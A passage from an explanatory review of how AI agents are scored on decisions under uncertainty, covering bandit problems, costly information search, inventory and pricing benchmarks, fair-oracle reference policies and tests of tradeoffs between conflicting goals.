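$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.864$$

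The researchers ran 100 such games in four conditions. They varied whether the prompt stated the probabilities and whether the model used its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent followed the optimal policy.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities left out | 11% | 23% |
| Probabilities stated | 20% | 94% |

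With thinking on, stating the probabilities raised the average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the optimal policy's 0.649.

In the condition that produced the 23%, the agent didn't know which box was the likeliest, so it couldn't follow the reference policy, which depends on that information. The 23% is therefore not evidence of poor judgement. The difference between 20% and 94% is more informative, because the agent had the probabilities in both conditions and could use them only when it reasoned at length.

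There may also be a small error in the answer key. Ding and colleagues state the optimal rule as committing if the probability of one box exceeds γ, and otherwise checking the most likely box. With three boxes, the second half of this rule can give the wrong choice. If γ is 0.65 in the example above, following the rule means checking, for an expected reward of 0.585, while committing at once gives 0.6. If the scoring follows this rule, a model that worked out the better choice would count as a mismatch.

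In real tasks, nobody hands the agent the probabilities, so the researchers also tested two tasks where they had to estimate them. In the first, the agent answers questions about obscure facts and can either rely on memory or retrieve documents at a cost. Retrieval pays if

$$\gamma \cdot p_{\text{ret}} \ge p_{\text{da}}$$

where the two probabilities are the agent's chances of being right with and without the documents. Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 57.8% after retrieval. For a question with average chances, retrieval therefore pays only if γ is at least about 0.39.

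The researchers estimated the model's chance of answering correctly from memory by asking how confident it was, then correcting its reply using its record on other questions. Before the correction, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Most of that gap must have been overconfidence, since the model was so rarely right. The correction cut the gap to about 3 points.

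In the second task, the agent writes code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It can run a test that reveals one feature of the format, or try its code and see whether it works, and each action has its own discount. File names give hints about the format. The researchers trained a separate small model to turn the name into probabilities, which they gave to the agent.

The gains were much smaller than with the boxes. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293 on the questions and from 0.229 to 0.240 on the files. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for good results, raised the average on the files to 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without the probabilities always ran at least one test before trying any code, even when trying the code would have reduced the reward less. It got 99.7% of the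 answers right, but it hadn't learned when a test was worth running.

### Shopping when each look costs $10

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which an agent has to request each piece of product information separately. According to Market Business News, their working paper, revised in October 2026 and not peer-reviewed, tested eight language models on a choice between coffee products. The instruction either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and each request for information was either free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows the average percentage of sessions in which the models chose the product with the lowest price per weight.

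| Instruction | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

When the instruction was vague and requests cost $10, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents part of the price, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and models still sometimes skipped the weight.

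The drop from 89% to 29% may be a sensible response to the charge rather than a failure. In the shop with three packs of coffee, an agent that already knows the prices would have to pay $30 for the three weights. Knowing them would let it choose B over A and save 0.6 cents per gram, which covers the $30 only if the household buys more than 5 kg. A careful shopper buying a single pack would not pay for the weights.

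On that view, the 83% is harder to defend than the 29%, because the agents spent far more on information than they could save on a pack of coffee. The 83% makes sense if the specific instruction means the user wants the lowest price per weight whatever the search costs, or if the models didn't treat the simulated dollars as the user's money. The costly condition has no optimal choice until someone states how to weigh the charge against the price of the coffee. The 6% of misses with a specific instruction and free requests are clearer errors, because the agents could have looked without spending anything.

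The large effect of the wording shows that the agents were not simply comparing the charge with the likely saving. They may have read the vague instruction as a different goal, such as finding the lowest price on the tag, which would make the weight irrelevant. A test with charges from one cent to $10 and a stated quantity of coffee to buy would help tell these explanations apart. An agent that compares the charge with the likely saving would still pay one cent to learn the weight, while an agent that reacts to any charge would not.

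Agents don't seem to search too little in general when searching takes little effort. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with field data on human shoppers and found that the models searched more extensively. This may be the right policy for an agent, because opening another product page takes less time and attention for an agent than for a person.

Some agents stop early, as GPT-5-mini did when searching for a moisturiser in *MemoryArena*. A product four results further down would have saved $6.54, so in hindsight, searching further would have been worthwhile if checking each result cost less than about $1.63. But the model had to decide before it knew the other prices, so a fair score would depend on the prices it could reasonably have expected.

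### Learning which option pays

In Pandora's box, the agent knows the odds and pays a stated price to look. In a multi-armed bandit, it has to learn the odds from experience, and the price of trying an uncertain option is the reward it could have earned from a better one. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". There are *K* options, called arms, and each arm *a* has an average reward μₐ that the agent doesn't know. In each of *T* rounds, the agent chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The expected regret adds up over the rounds:

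$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm. To keep regret low, the agent has to explore, which means trying arms it knows little about, and also exploit, which means using the arm that has paid best so far.

A greedy agent tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. Suppose every arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. If the best arm gives 0 on its first trial and another arm gives 1, the agent never tries the best arm again, because the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other arm's average stays above 0.

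A standard remedy is an algorithm called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". One common version, UCB1, first tries every arm once and then chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where the first term is the arm's average reward so far, *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n*ₐ is how often the agent has tried the arm. The second term is a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 20 rounds, one arm has averaged 0.6 over 16 trials and another 0.5 over four. Their values are about 1.21 and 1.72, so UCB1 picks the second arm although its average is lower.

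In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models date from 2023 and are now far behind the leading ones. In the main problem, the best of five arms paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The researchers counted suffix failures, meaning runs in which the model never chose the best arm again after a certain round. With the simplest prompt and 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs were suffix failures.

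Total rewards did not reveal this problem in shorter tests. In five of ten 100-round runs, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt never chose the best arm in the second half. Yet its median reward, on a scale from 0 for the poorer arms to 1 for the best, was 0.63, against 0.55 for UCB. The model tended to settle on one arm early, so it did very well in the runs where it settled on the best one. Over many more rounds, UCB would improve, while the model would keep earning low rewards in the runs where it had settled on a poor arm.

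Only GPT-4 worked reliably, and only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had tried each arm and the average reward from each. When the researchers replaced the summary with a plain list of past rounds, suffix failures rose from 3% to 12%. As in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, the model did much better when it didn't have to work out the relevant numbers itself.

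### Knowing the right arm and choosing another

A model given the right numbers may still not act on them. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often an agent states the right action and how often it takes it. Earlier work had described the gap in games. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it in bandit problems, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

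For this test, the researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each arm's value and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if the arm with the highest calculated value also had the highest true value, which happened in 87% of cases. Even when its reasoning was correct, the model mostly chose a greedy action, meaning the arm with the highest UCB value among those it had already tried. The paper reports that 21% of choices were optimal. It gives the share of greedy choices as 58% in its analysis and 64% in its introduction.

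By these definitions, the greedy and optimal choices can differ only if the model has never tried the optimal arm. The measured gap therefore mostly reflects a failure to try new arms, even after the model has worked out that it should. Other results fit this reading. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the arms on average and did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds. When the researchers made the models try every arm once at the start, the largest came close to UCB's performance.

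UCB is a strong reference policy but not an exact optimum. With 20 arms and only 50 rounds, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB, which spends its first 20 rounds trying every arm. An agent with little time left to use what it learns can be right to leave some arms untried, so a low share of arms tried does not always indicate a mistake. However, an agent that is explicitly told to use UCB and fails to do so has made a mistake.

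Training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After reinforcement learning on bandit tasks, the smallest model tried more arms and had lower regret. Adding a reward during training for each new arm the model tried raised the share of arms it tried from about 50% to 70%.

Some evidence suggests that the gap persists in newer models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' beliefs with their actions in games where each player lacks some information. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) measures the gap in long supply-chain tasks, where an agent must infer hidden changes in demand.

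### Labels, sampling and newer models

Some newer models match the standard algorithm on simple bandits. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on problems with three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25. The prompt included each arm's average reward so far, the kind of summary that had helped GPT-4. The researchers named the arms with random strings, with correct rank labels such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or with those labels swapped so that "Highest" marked the worst arm. The table gives normalised regret, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst, as a range over three versions of the task.

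| Agent | Random labels | Correct rank labels | Swapped rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random labels, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1, which does not use the labels. With swapped rank labels, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the worst arm, although trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. Gemini did far better with these labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the misleading labels were based on general knowledge about clothes.

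Trusting a label can be reasonable, since product names usually mean something. In the plain bandit version, Qwen's regret was 0.00 with correct rank labels and 0.79 with swapped ones. Its average regret would be lower than UCB1's only if the labels were correct more than about 81% of the time. An agent could do better than both Qwen and UCB1 by trying the arm marked "Highest" first and then checking the others.

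The models may not have checked because a reward of 25 looks acceptable to someone who doesn't know that 75 is possible. Models explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the arms were the same. So how much an agent explores may depend on whether a result looks good in isolation.

All of these bandit scores combine two skills, choosing what to look at and drawing the right conclusion from it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated them with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green with equal chance. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the mostly red button. Only the final answer is scored, so presses carry no penalty, and the player can't choose the number of rounds.

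The optimal player updates the probabilities after every press. One red result raises a button's probability of being the special one from 25% to 37.5%, while one green result lowers it to 6.25%. The researchers proved by exact computation that the best policy is always to press the likeliest button available, which leads to the right answer in 67.8% of games. They then split a player's shortfall into two parts:

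$$S^{*} - S = (S^{*} - S_{\text{inf}}) + (S_{\text{inf}} - S)$$

Here *S*\* is the optimal success rate, *S* is the player's actual rate, and *S*ᵢₙf is the rate the player would have reached by drawing the best conclusion from the results of the same button presses. The first bracket is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons, and the second is the loss from misreading the evidence.

Human players succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly as often as the best language models. Several models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at interpreting the evidence, but every model lost more than people did by pressing the wrong buttons. Longer reasoning reduced the models' loss from misreading evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their loss from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. People also followed the optimal pressing rule more closely, especially in rounds where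 the game blocked the most likely button and the player had to choose the next best.

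## Scoring choices made without full information

In the game of four buttons, even the optimal player names the right button in only 67.8% of games, because the evidence is often inconclusive. An evaluator who compared that player with one who already knew the answer would count the other 32.2% of games as mistakes. When an agent has to choose without all the facts, its score depends on how much information the reference policy has.

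### One stock order, three references

Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop. Each unit costs $4 and sells for $10, and unsold units are worthless. Demand will be 100 units with probability 0.8, or 200 units with probability 0.2.

| Order | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 200 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 200 units | $200 | $1,200 | $400 |

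The agent should order 100 units. Each additional unit earns $6 with probability 0.2 and loses $4 with probability 0.8, which lowers the expected profit by $2.

This is an example of the newsvendor problem, a standard problem in inventory management. Its general solution uses a number called the critical ratio:

$$\frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o} = \frac{6}{6+4} = 0.6$$

Here *c*ᵤ is the profit the shop loses on each unit it is short, and *c*ₒ is its loss on each unit left over. The best order is the smallest quantity that covers demand with at least this probability. An order of 100 covers demand with probability 0.8, so it is large enough.

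If the reference is the hindsight optimum, the shop orders 100 or 200 units to match the demand that occurs, and earns an average of 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 1,200 = $720. An agent that always makes the best choice open to it earns $600, so it scores only 83%.

A reference policy with privileged information has some of the facts the agent lacks, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose there is a festival nearby in 40% of cases. Demand is 200 in half of those cases and 100 in all others. A policy with access to the festival calendar orders 200 before a festival, for an expected profit of $700, and 100 at other times, for a profit of $600. Its average profit is $640. Without the calendar, the best an agent can do is always order 100, which earns $600, so a faultless agent scores 94% against this policy.

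A fair oracle, limited to the agent's information, orders 100 and earns $600, so a faultless agent scores 100%.

The shortfall against the hindsight optimum therefore has two parts:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} - V_{\text{agent}} = (V_{\text{hindsight}} - V_{\text{fair}}) + (V_{\text{fair}} - V_{\text{agent}})$$

An agent that always orders 150 units has an expected profit of $500, which is $220 below the hindsight optimum. Of that gap, $120 comes from not knowing demand in advance and $100 from ordering badly. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues against reporting only the total, because the learner cannot remove the part caused by missing information.

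Comparing an agent with a fair oracle is informative only over many cases, because a careless agent can do better in a single case. For example, an agent that always orders 200 earns $1,200 when demand is high, twice as much as the fair oracle, but it earns $200 less on average.

### Measuring against hindsight

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five language models, all now far behind the leading ones, on inventory problems. For the newsvendor problem, they measured how strongly average demand pulled the models away from the best order. If μ is average demand and *q*\* is the best order, the agent's order is

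$$q = \mu + (1-\alpha)(q^{*} - \mu)$$

In the example above, average demand is 120, so an agent with α = 0 orders 100 and one with α = 1 orders 120. GPT-4o had α values of 1 and 0.925, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not shift its orders toward the average. This comparison is fair because *q*\* depends only on the costs and on probabilities that apply before anyone knows the demand.

In another task, where orders repeat and delivery times vary, Zhao and colleagues used hindsight. They computed which orders would have been best for the demand and delivery times that actually occurred, and measured the agent's distance from them:

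$$d = \sqrt{\sum_m (a_m - a_m^{*})^2}$$

They argue that this distance distinguishes models better than outcomes do. For example, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B each ran out of stock in about a quarter of periods, but their distances were 467 and 608. However, average cost is also an outcome, and theirs differed clearly, at 332 and 649.

A distance of this kind can give a better score to a less profitable order. If the shop faces the same stock decision many times, an agent that always orders 100 earns $600 on average and has a root-mean-square distance from actual demand of about 45 units. An agent that always orders 120, the average demand, earns $560 but has a distance of only 40. The measure would therefore give a better score to an agent with the bias that Zhao and colleagues look for in the newsvendor problem, which is ordering the average. Their formula for repeated orders also accounts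 for storage and shortage costs, but it still measures the distance from quantities the agent could not have known.

A shortfall in profit doesn't have this problem. The hindsight optimum in the stock example is $720 for every agent, so ranking agents by shortfall or by profit gives the same order. The two rankings can differ when an agent's choices affect its later opportunities.

### A ceiling that moves

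*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* describes an auction benchmark in which an agent competes with three rule-based sellers for 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds. The agent chooses a product version and a price for each customer. Each customer buys the offer with the largest difference between its value to them and its price. The agent doesn't see customers' preferences, and half the customers change theirs partway through.

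Suppose a customer values a product at $90, the agent can make it for $76, and the best rival offer would leave the customer $6 better off. The agent could win with a price just under $84 and earn almost $8. If it charges $79, it wins but earns $5 less than it could have. If it charges $86, it loses the sale and the $8. The researchers total the two kinds of loss separately, as regret from underpricing and regret from lost sales.

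In general, if *V* is the customer's value for version *x*, *c* is the agent's cost and *q* is what the best rival offer is worth to the customer, the highest possible profit in hindsight is

$$\pi^{*} = \max_{x}\,\max\big(V(x) - q - c(x),\; 0\big)$$

The table shows averages for some of the models. The hindsight maximum is the sum of the profit and the two kinds of regret.

| Model and setting | Profit | Lost sales | Underpricing | Hindsight maximum | Share earned |
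|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | $2,678 | $3,628 | $9,282 | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | $2,769 | $2,861 | $3,769 | $9,399 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | $2,614 | $1,565 | $4,264 | $8,443 | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | $1,570 | $5,058 | $8,564 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4, default (no effort) | $266 | $7,703 | $3,054 | $11,023 | 2.5% |

The maximum differs between models because the rival sellers raise their prices after a win and lower them after a loss. An agent that wins often faces cheaper rivals and has less to gain in later rounds. GPT-5.4 at its default setting lost almost two-thirds of its auctions, and its maximum was the highest in the table. Gemini earned a larger share of its maximum than Opus at its default setting, but a smaller profit. When the researchers recalculated the shares using the same typical rival offers for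 every model, Opus came out ahead, with 29.3% to Gemini's 27.6%.

The split into two kinds of regret can also mislead, because total underpricing regret depends partly on how many auctions the agent wins. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's underpricing regret rose by about $2,000, but it won 76% of auctions instead of 36%, so it had many more chances to underprice. Its underpricing per auction won fell from roughly $4.50 to $3.50.

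No model earned even a third of its hindsight maximum, but this doesn't show how much better an agent could have done. To earn the maximum, an agent would have needed to know each customer's preferences, when they changed, and the rivals' sealed offers. It would also have won more often, which would have lowered the rivals' later prices and the maximum.

A comparison with a simple algorithm is easier to interpret. The researchers ran Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, in the same market. The algorithm was told only whether it had won each auction, while the language models were also told the winning offer. It earned $1,426, more than six of the models did at their default settings.

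### A reference policy with hidden data

In *RetailBench*'s simulated supermarket, the reference policy uses data that agents cannot see, including each supplier's quality score and the effect of each news event. Its fixed rules are to stock the two products with the best past profits in each category, buy from the supplier with the highest quality, and charge the price that earned the most in the past.

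The researchers state that this policy is not optimal, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what an agent can earn. Privileged information helps a policy only if the policy uses it well. In the stock example, a policy that read the festival calendar but ordered 200 units regardless would earn only $400.

After 180 days, the reference policy had a net worth of 131,510. GPT-5.5 had the highest net worth of the seven models, 24,351, which was less than the 30,000 the shop started with.

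The gap of about 107,000 has several causes, and their effects can't be separated using the total alone. The reference policy had the hidden data and no limits on memory or prompt length. The researchers had also tuned its restocking rule in the same kind of environment. However, they report only the best run for each model, which makes the models look better than they are on average.

Hidden data don't explain the whole gap. The pricing rule relies on sales and cost records that agents could look up, yet GPT-5.5's prices were on average 17.9% away from the best historical price, compared with 2.0% for the reference policy. No model ordered or repriced more than about 8 products a day on average, compared with 38 for the reference policy. The researchers could measure how much the hidden data help by running the same rules with return rates and customer reviews in place of the quality scores.

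A simple policy at the lower end would also help. The shop pays 600 a day in rent, so it would run out of money in 50 days if it bought and sold nothing. The best runs of four of the seven models lasted 58 to 73 days, not much longer.

### How STOCKTAKE builds a fair oracle

Sagar Deb and Ashwanth Krishnan designed *STOCKTAKE* so they could compute a reference policy without giving it the hidden facts. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Demand is normally about 20 units a week. Sea freight through the Suez Canal costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. The agent must write down its reasons before each order.

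Six hidden processes affect these costs.

| Process | Example of trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A seasonal rise to 30 units a week | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier ships nothing | A scorecard that looks one level better than the truth |
| Freight | Rates rise to four times the normal level | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion holds up every shipment | Waiting times, from about 1 day to about 16 |
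| Quality | 6% of units are defective | A noisy result of "accept", "marginal" or "reject" |
| Canal | A closure sends ships around Africa | Exact counts of ships, which fall equally in a false alarm |

Each process is a Markov chain, which means the probabilities for next week depend only on the current condition, including how long it has lasted. The processes don't affect one another, and the agent can't affect them. The researchers can therefore generate all 26 weeks of hidden conditions and visible signals in advance from a single number, called a seed. Every policy they run on that seed faces the same events.

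The oracle works out how likely each hidden condition is from the signals, using a procedure called a Bayes filter. If *b*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of condition *x* in week *t*, *P* gives the chance of moving between conditions and *Q* the chance of seeing signal *yₜ* under each condition, the weekly update is

$$b_t(x) \propto Q(y_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x')$$

For example, after a warning period, the canal has a 0.5 chance of closing and a 0.2 chance of a false alarm. Either one causes the same fall in ship counts during the first week. When the counts fall, the probability of a real closure is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. A week later, the counts recover if it was a false alarm and stay low if the canal closed.

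To choose an action, the oracle simulates about 200 possible futures consistent with these probabilities. It estimates the cost of each option on a short list in those futures and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Because the simulations involve chance, the researchers run the oracle 20 times per seed and average the costs.

At the lower end of the scale is a floor policy that ignores all six kinds of signal. Every week, it orders enough to bring the total in stock and in transit up to a fixed target:

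$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L} = 20 \times 4 + 1.67 \times 4 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 93$$

Here μ is average weekly demand, σ is its standard deviation, and *L* is the three-week delivery time plus the week until the next order. A missed sale costs $20 and an extra unit costs $1 a week, so the critical ratio, which determines the safety factor *z*, is 20 / (20 + 1), or about 0.95.

The agent's skill score is a normalised score with the floor policy at 0 and the oracle at 1:

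$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{floor}} - C_{\text{oracle}}}$$

On seed 1, the floor policy cost $9,101, Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539 and the oracle cost $6,932. Claude saved $562 relative to the floor policy and the oracle saved $2,169, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) uses the same kind of scale for games with hidden information, from a simple agent to a Bayesian agent.

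### Right diagnosis, wrong order

In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of 50 seeds chosen from a pool of 200. They left out seeds where the floor policy and the oracle cost nearly the same, and favoured seeds where three or more problems overlapped. The scores therefore measure performance in difficult periods, which may not be typical of an importer's year.

A smaller language model read the agents' written reasons and recorded which of the six processes they named as a current problem. The detection rate is the share of 283 hidden failures that the agent named at some point after the failure began.

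| Model | Failures detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor | Diagnosed weeks with a stockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models noticed most failures, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. The two models with negative mean scores named problems slightly sooner than the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result depends on whether the mean or the median is used, because its median is above the floor but some very low scores pull down its mean. Skill scores can become extreme when the floor and the oracle cost similar amounts, so the researchers flagged three seeds where the difference was less than $700. They excluded a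 fourth seed from the skill averages because the floor policy cost less than the oracle.

The last column measures the knowing-doing gap, which earlier work had found in bandit problems. Here, the gap is how often the agent ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. On the 15 seeds with long port congestion and rising demand, it was between 34% and 43%.

Not all of these stockouts are mistakes, because sea freight takes at least three weeks and an empty shelf may result from an order the agent placed before the trouble started. For every model, stockouts were also more common in weeks when the agent named a real problem than in weeks when it missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. The oracle's stockout rate in the same weeks would show how many were avoidable.

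The rate also doesn't show when an agent spends too much to avoid stockouts. Grok 4.5 had the fewest stockouts in diagnosed weeks but a negative skill score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a skill score of −1.45 on a seed with a two-week canal closure. It diagnosed the closure correctly, but it fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units by sea when 117 were already in transit.

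Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake on seed 1. It detected the port trouble in week 16 and skipped its order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it counted 104 units stuck in transit as four to five weeks of supply and again ordered nothing. It was out of stock for four consecutive weeks. The oracle had kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

On the nine seeds where Claude did worse than the floor policy, it spent more on air freight than the whole difference in cost. It placed about nine in ten of those air orders during a real disruption. But a unit sent by air costs $15 and a missed sale costs $20, so air freight saves money only if the unit is very likely to prevent a missed sale, and knowing that the port is congested isn't enough to establish that.

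GPT-5.4 rarely used some of the protective measures, which Deb and Krishnan count as a weakness. For example, it ordered no quality inspections on 63% of the seeds with quality failures. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of defective units. In a batch of 20 units with 6% defective, it would save about $13 in repairs, or $29 if every recovered unit also prevented a missed sale. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been right not to inspect batches of ordinary size.

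### How fair is the oracle?

The oracle and the agent receive the same weekly signals, but the oracle also has the true probabilities behind the six processes, while the agent has only a description in words. That description includes the fact that a false alarm at the canal looks like a real closure for one week, but not the odds that lead to the 71% figure. It also omits the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks. The oracle can use this number to calculate that an early-stage congestion has about a 61% chance of lasting three more weeks, the time a new order takes to arrive. An agent can hardly learn such numbers from a few disruptions in 26 weeks.

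Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference but still attribute the shortfall in skill to acting on beliefs rather than forming them. The evidence for that is weaker than the detection rates suggest. An agent that names the port as a problem may still misjudge how long the congestion will last, which determines what it should order. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so an agent that reported all six problems every week would score 100%. And the oracle can simulate hundreds of futures, while the agents had no tool for running code.

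In other respects the oracle is at a disadvantage. It considers only three order sizes, which are nothing, four weeks of expected demand and six weeks of expected demand, while the agent can order any number of units from 0 to 100. The agent can also pay for reports that reveal the true state of the canal or the cheapest supplier, which the oracle never buys. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) defines the best attainable result in a way that makes both kinds of difference explicit:

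$$J^{*}(I, A) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(I,A)} J(\pi)$$

This is the highest score *J* of any policy that uses only the information *I* and the actions *A*. More information or more actions can never lower it. A strictly fair oracle would find the best policy for the agent's own *I* and *A*. The oracle in *STOCKTAKE* has better information about the probabilities than the agent but fewer actions, and it estimates costs by assuming that later orders will follow a simple rule.

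Agents did better than the oracle in 33 of the 196 runs with a skill score. Some of these results may be luck, as with the agent that orders 200 units when demand happens to be high. Deb and Krishnan attribute the results to luck because they consider the oracle optimal on average. But the oracle only approximates the best action, even though it uses exact probabilities, so an agent could in principle beat it on average and a skill score of 1 is not the maximum.

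Repeated runs would help separate luck from better decisions. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), language models operating a supply chain placed different orders in repeated runs even though customer demand never changed. *STOCKTAKE* has one run per model and seed, so it can't show how much of a score comes from such variation.

The comparison with the floor policy avoids most of these objections, because that policy needs only the costs, the delivery time and a rough idea of normal demand. It had lower costs than Grok 4.5 on 29 of 50 seeds, so on those seeds Grok would have done better to ignore the signals and keep ordering up to the same target.

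A stricter fair oracle would start from the same description in words as the agent, but then "best" needs a further assumption. Suppose that the agent in the stock example knows only that the probability of high demand is between 0.1 and 0.6. Ordering 100 units still earns $600, while the expected profit from ordering 200 could be anywhere from $300 to $800. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, handle such cases with a weight α for pessimism, which combines the worst and best plausible values. For an order of 200, this gives

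$$\alpha \times 300 + (1-\alpha) \times 800 = 800 - 500\alpha$$

An agent with α below 0.4 should order 200, and a more pessimistic agent, with α above 0.4, should order 100, but the description doesn't determine which α is right.

An evaluator can avoid this choice by giving the agent the true probabilities, as Ding, Tomlin and Durrett did in their game with three boxes. Running *STOCKTAKE* with and without the probabilities in the instructions would show how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing them.

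## Measuring tradeoffs between conflicting goals

A task with two conflicting goals has no best choice until someone sets a number for how to trade one goal against the other, just as the stock example with uncertain odds had no best order until someone chose a weight for pessimism. Suppose a manager wants high revenue and equal pay, and asks an agent to divide work between Ana and Ben. Each day has one task of size 60 and one of size 40. Both workers earn $1 per unit of task size, but Ana brings in $3 per unit for the company and Ben brings in $1. The table shows three schedules over two days.

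| Schedule | Revenue | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does the large task both days | $440 | $40 |
| They take turns | $400 | $0 |
| Ben does the large task both days | $360 | $40 |

Giving Ben the large task both days is a mistake, because giving it to Ana brings in more revenue with the same pay gap. To choose between the other two schedules, the agent needs an exchange rate λ, which is the revenue the manager would give up to make the pay gap one dollar smaller. The objective is then

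$$V = \text{revenue} - \lambda \times \text{pay gap}$$

This gives 440 − 40λ if Ana does the large task both days and 400 if they take turns. Ana should do the large task both days if λ is below 1, and they should take turns if λ is above 1. An instruction to "maximise revenue and keep pay equal" does not include a value for λ, so it doesn't determine a best schedule.

An evaluator can still check whether the agent can pursue each goal alone, whether it makes the same tradeoff each time, and which goal it favours. A result that favours equal pay over revenue means little if the agent cannot raise revenue when asked to, or if it favours revenue on the next attempt.

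### Three scores for one tradeoff

Fish and colleagues, who also built the *EconEvals* benchmarks for procurement, scheduling and pricing, designed litmus tests for agents facing conflicting goals. Each test gives separate scores for competency at pursuing a single stated goal, for reliability, which measures consistency, and for which goal the agent favors, called the litmus score.

The simplest test concerns patience. The agent chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later on a user's behalf. For a delay of one year, the later sum ranges from $101 to $120, and the researchers ask each question 20 times, with the two options swapped in half of the repetitions. Someone with a yearly interest rate *r* finds the two options equally good when the later sum is

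$$x_r = 100\,e^{rT}$$

where *T* is the delay in years. A perfectly consistent agent would refuse every sum below this amount and accept every sum above it. If *f*(*x*) is the share of repetitions in which the agent accepts *x*, and *g*ᵣ(*x*) is 0 up to *x*ᵣ and 1 above it, the reliability score is

$$\text{reliability}(r) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\int_{X} |g_r(x) - f(x)|\,dx$$

where *X* is the range of sums tested. The researchers average this over four delays, from one month to five years. The litmus score is the interest rate that gives the highest reliability. An agent that chose at random would have a reliability of 0.5 whatever the rate.

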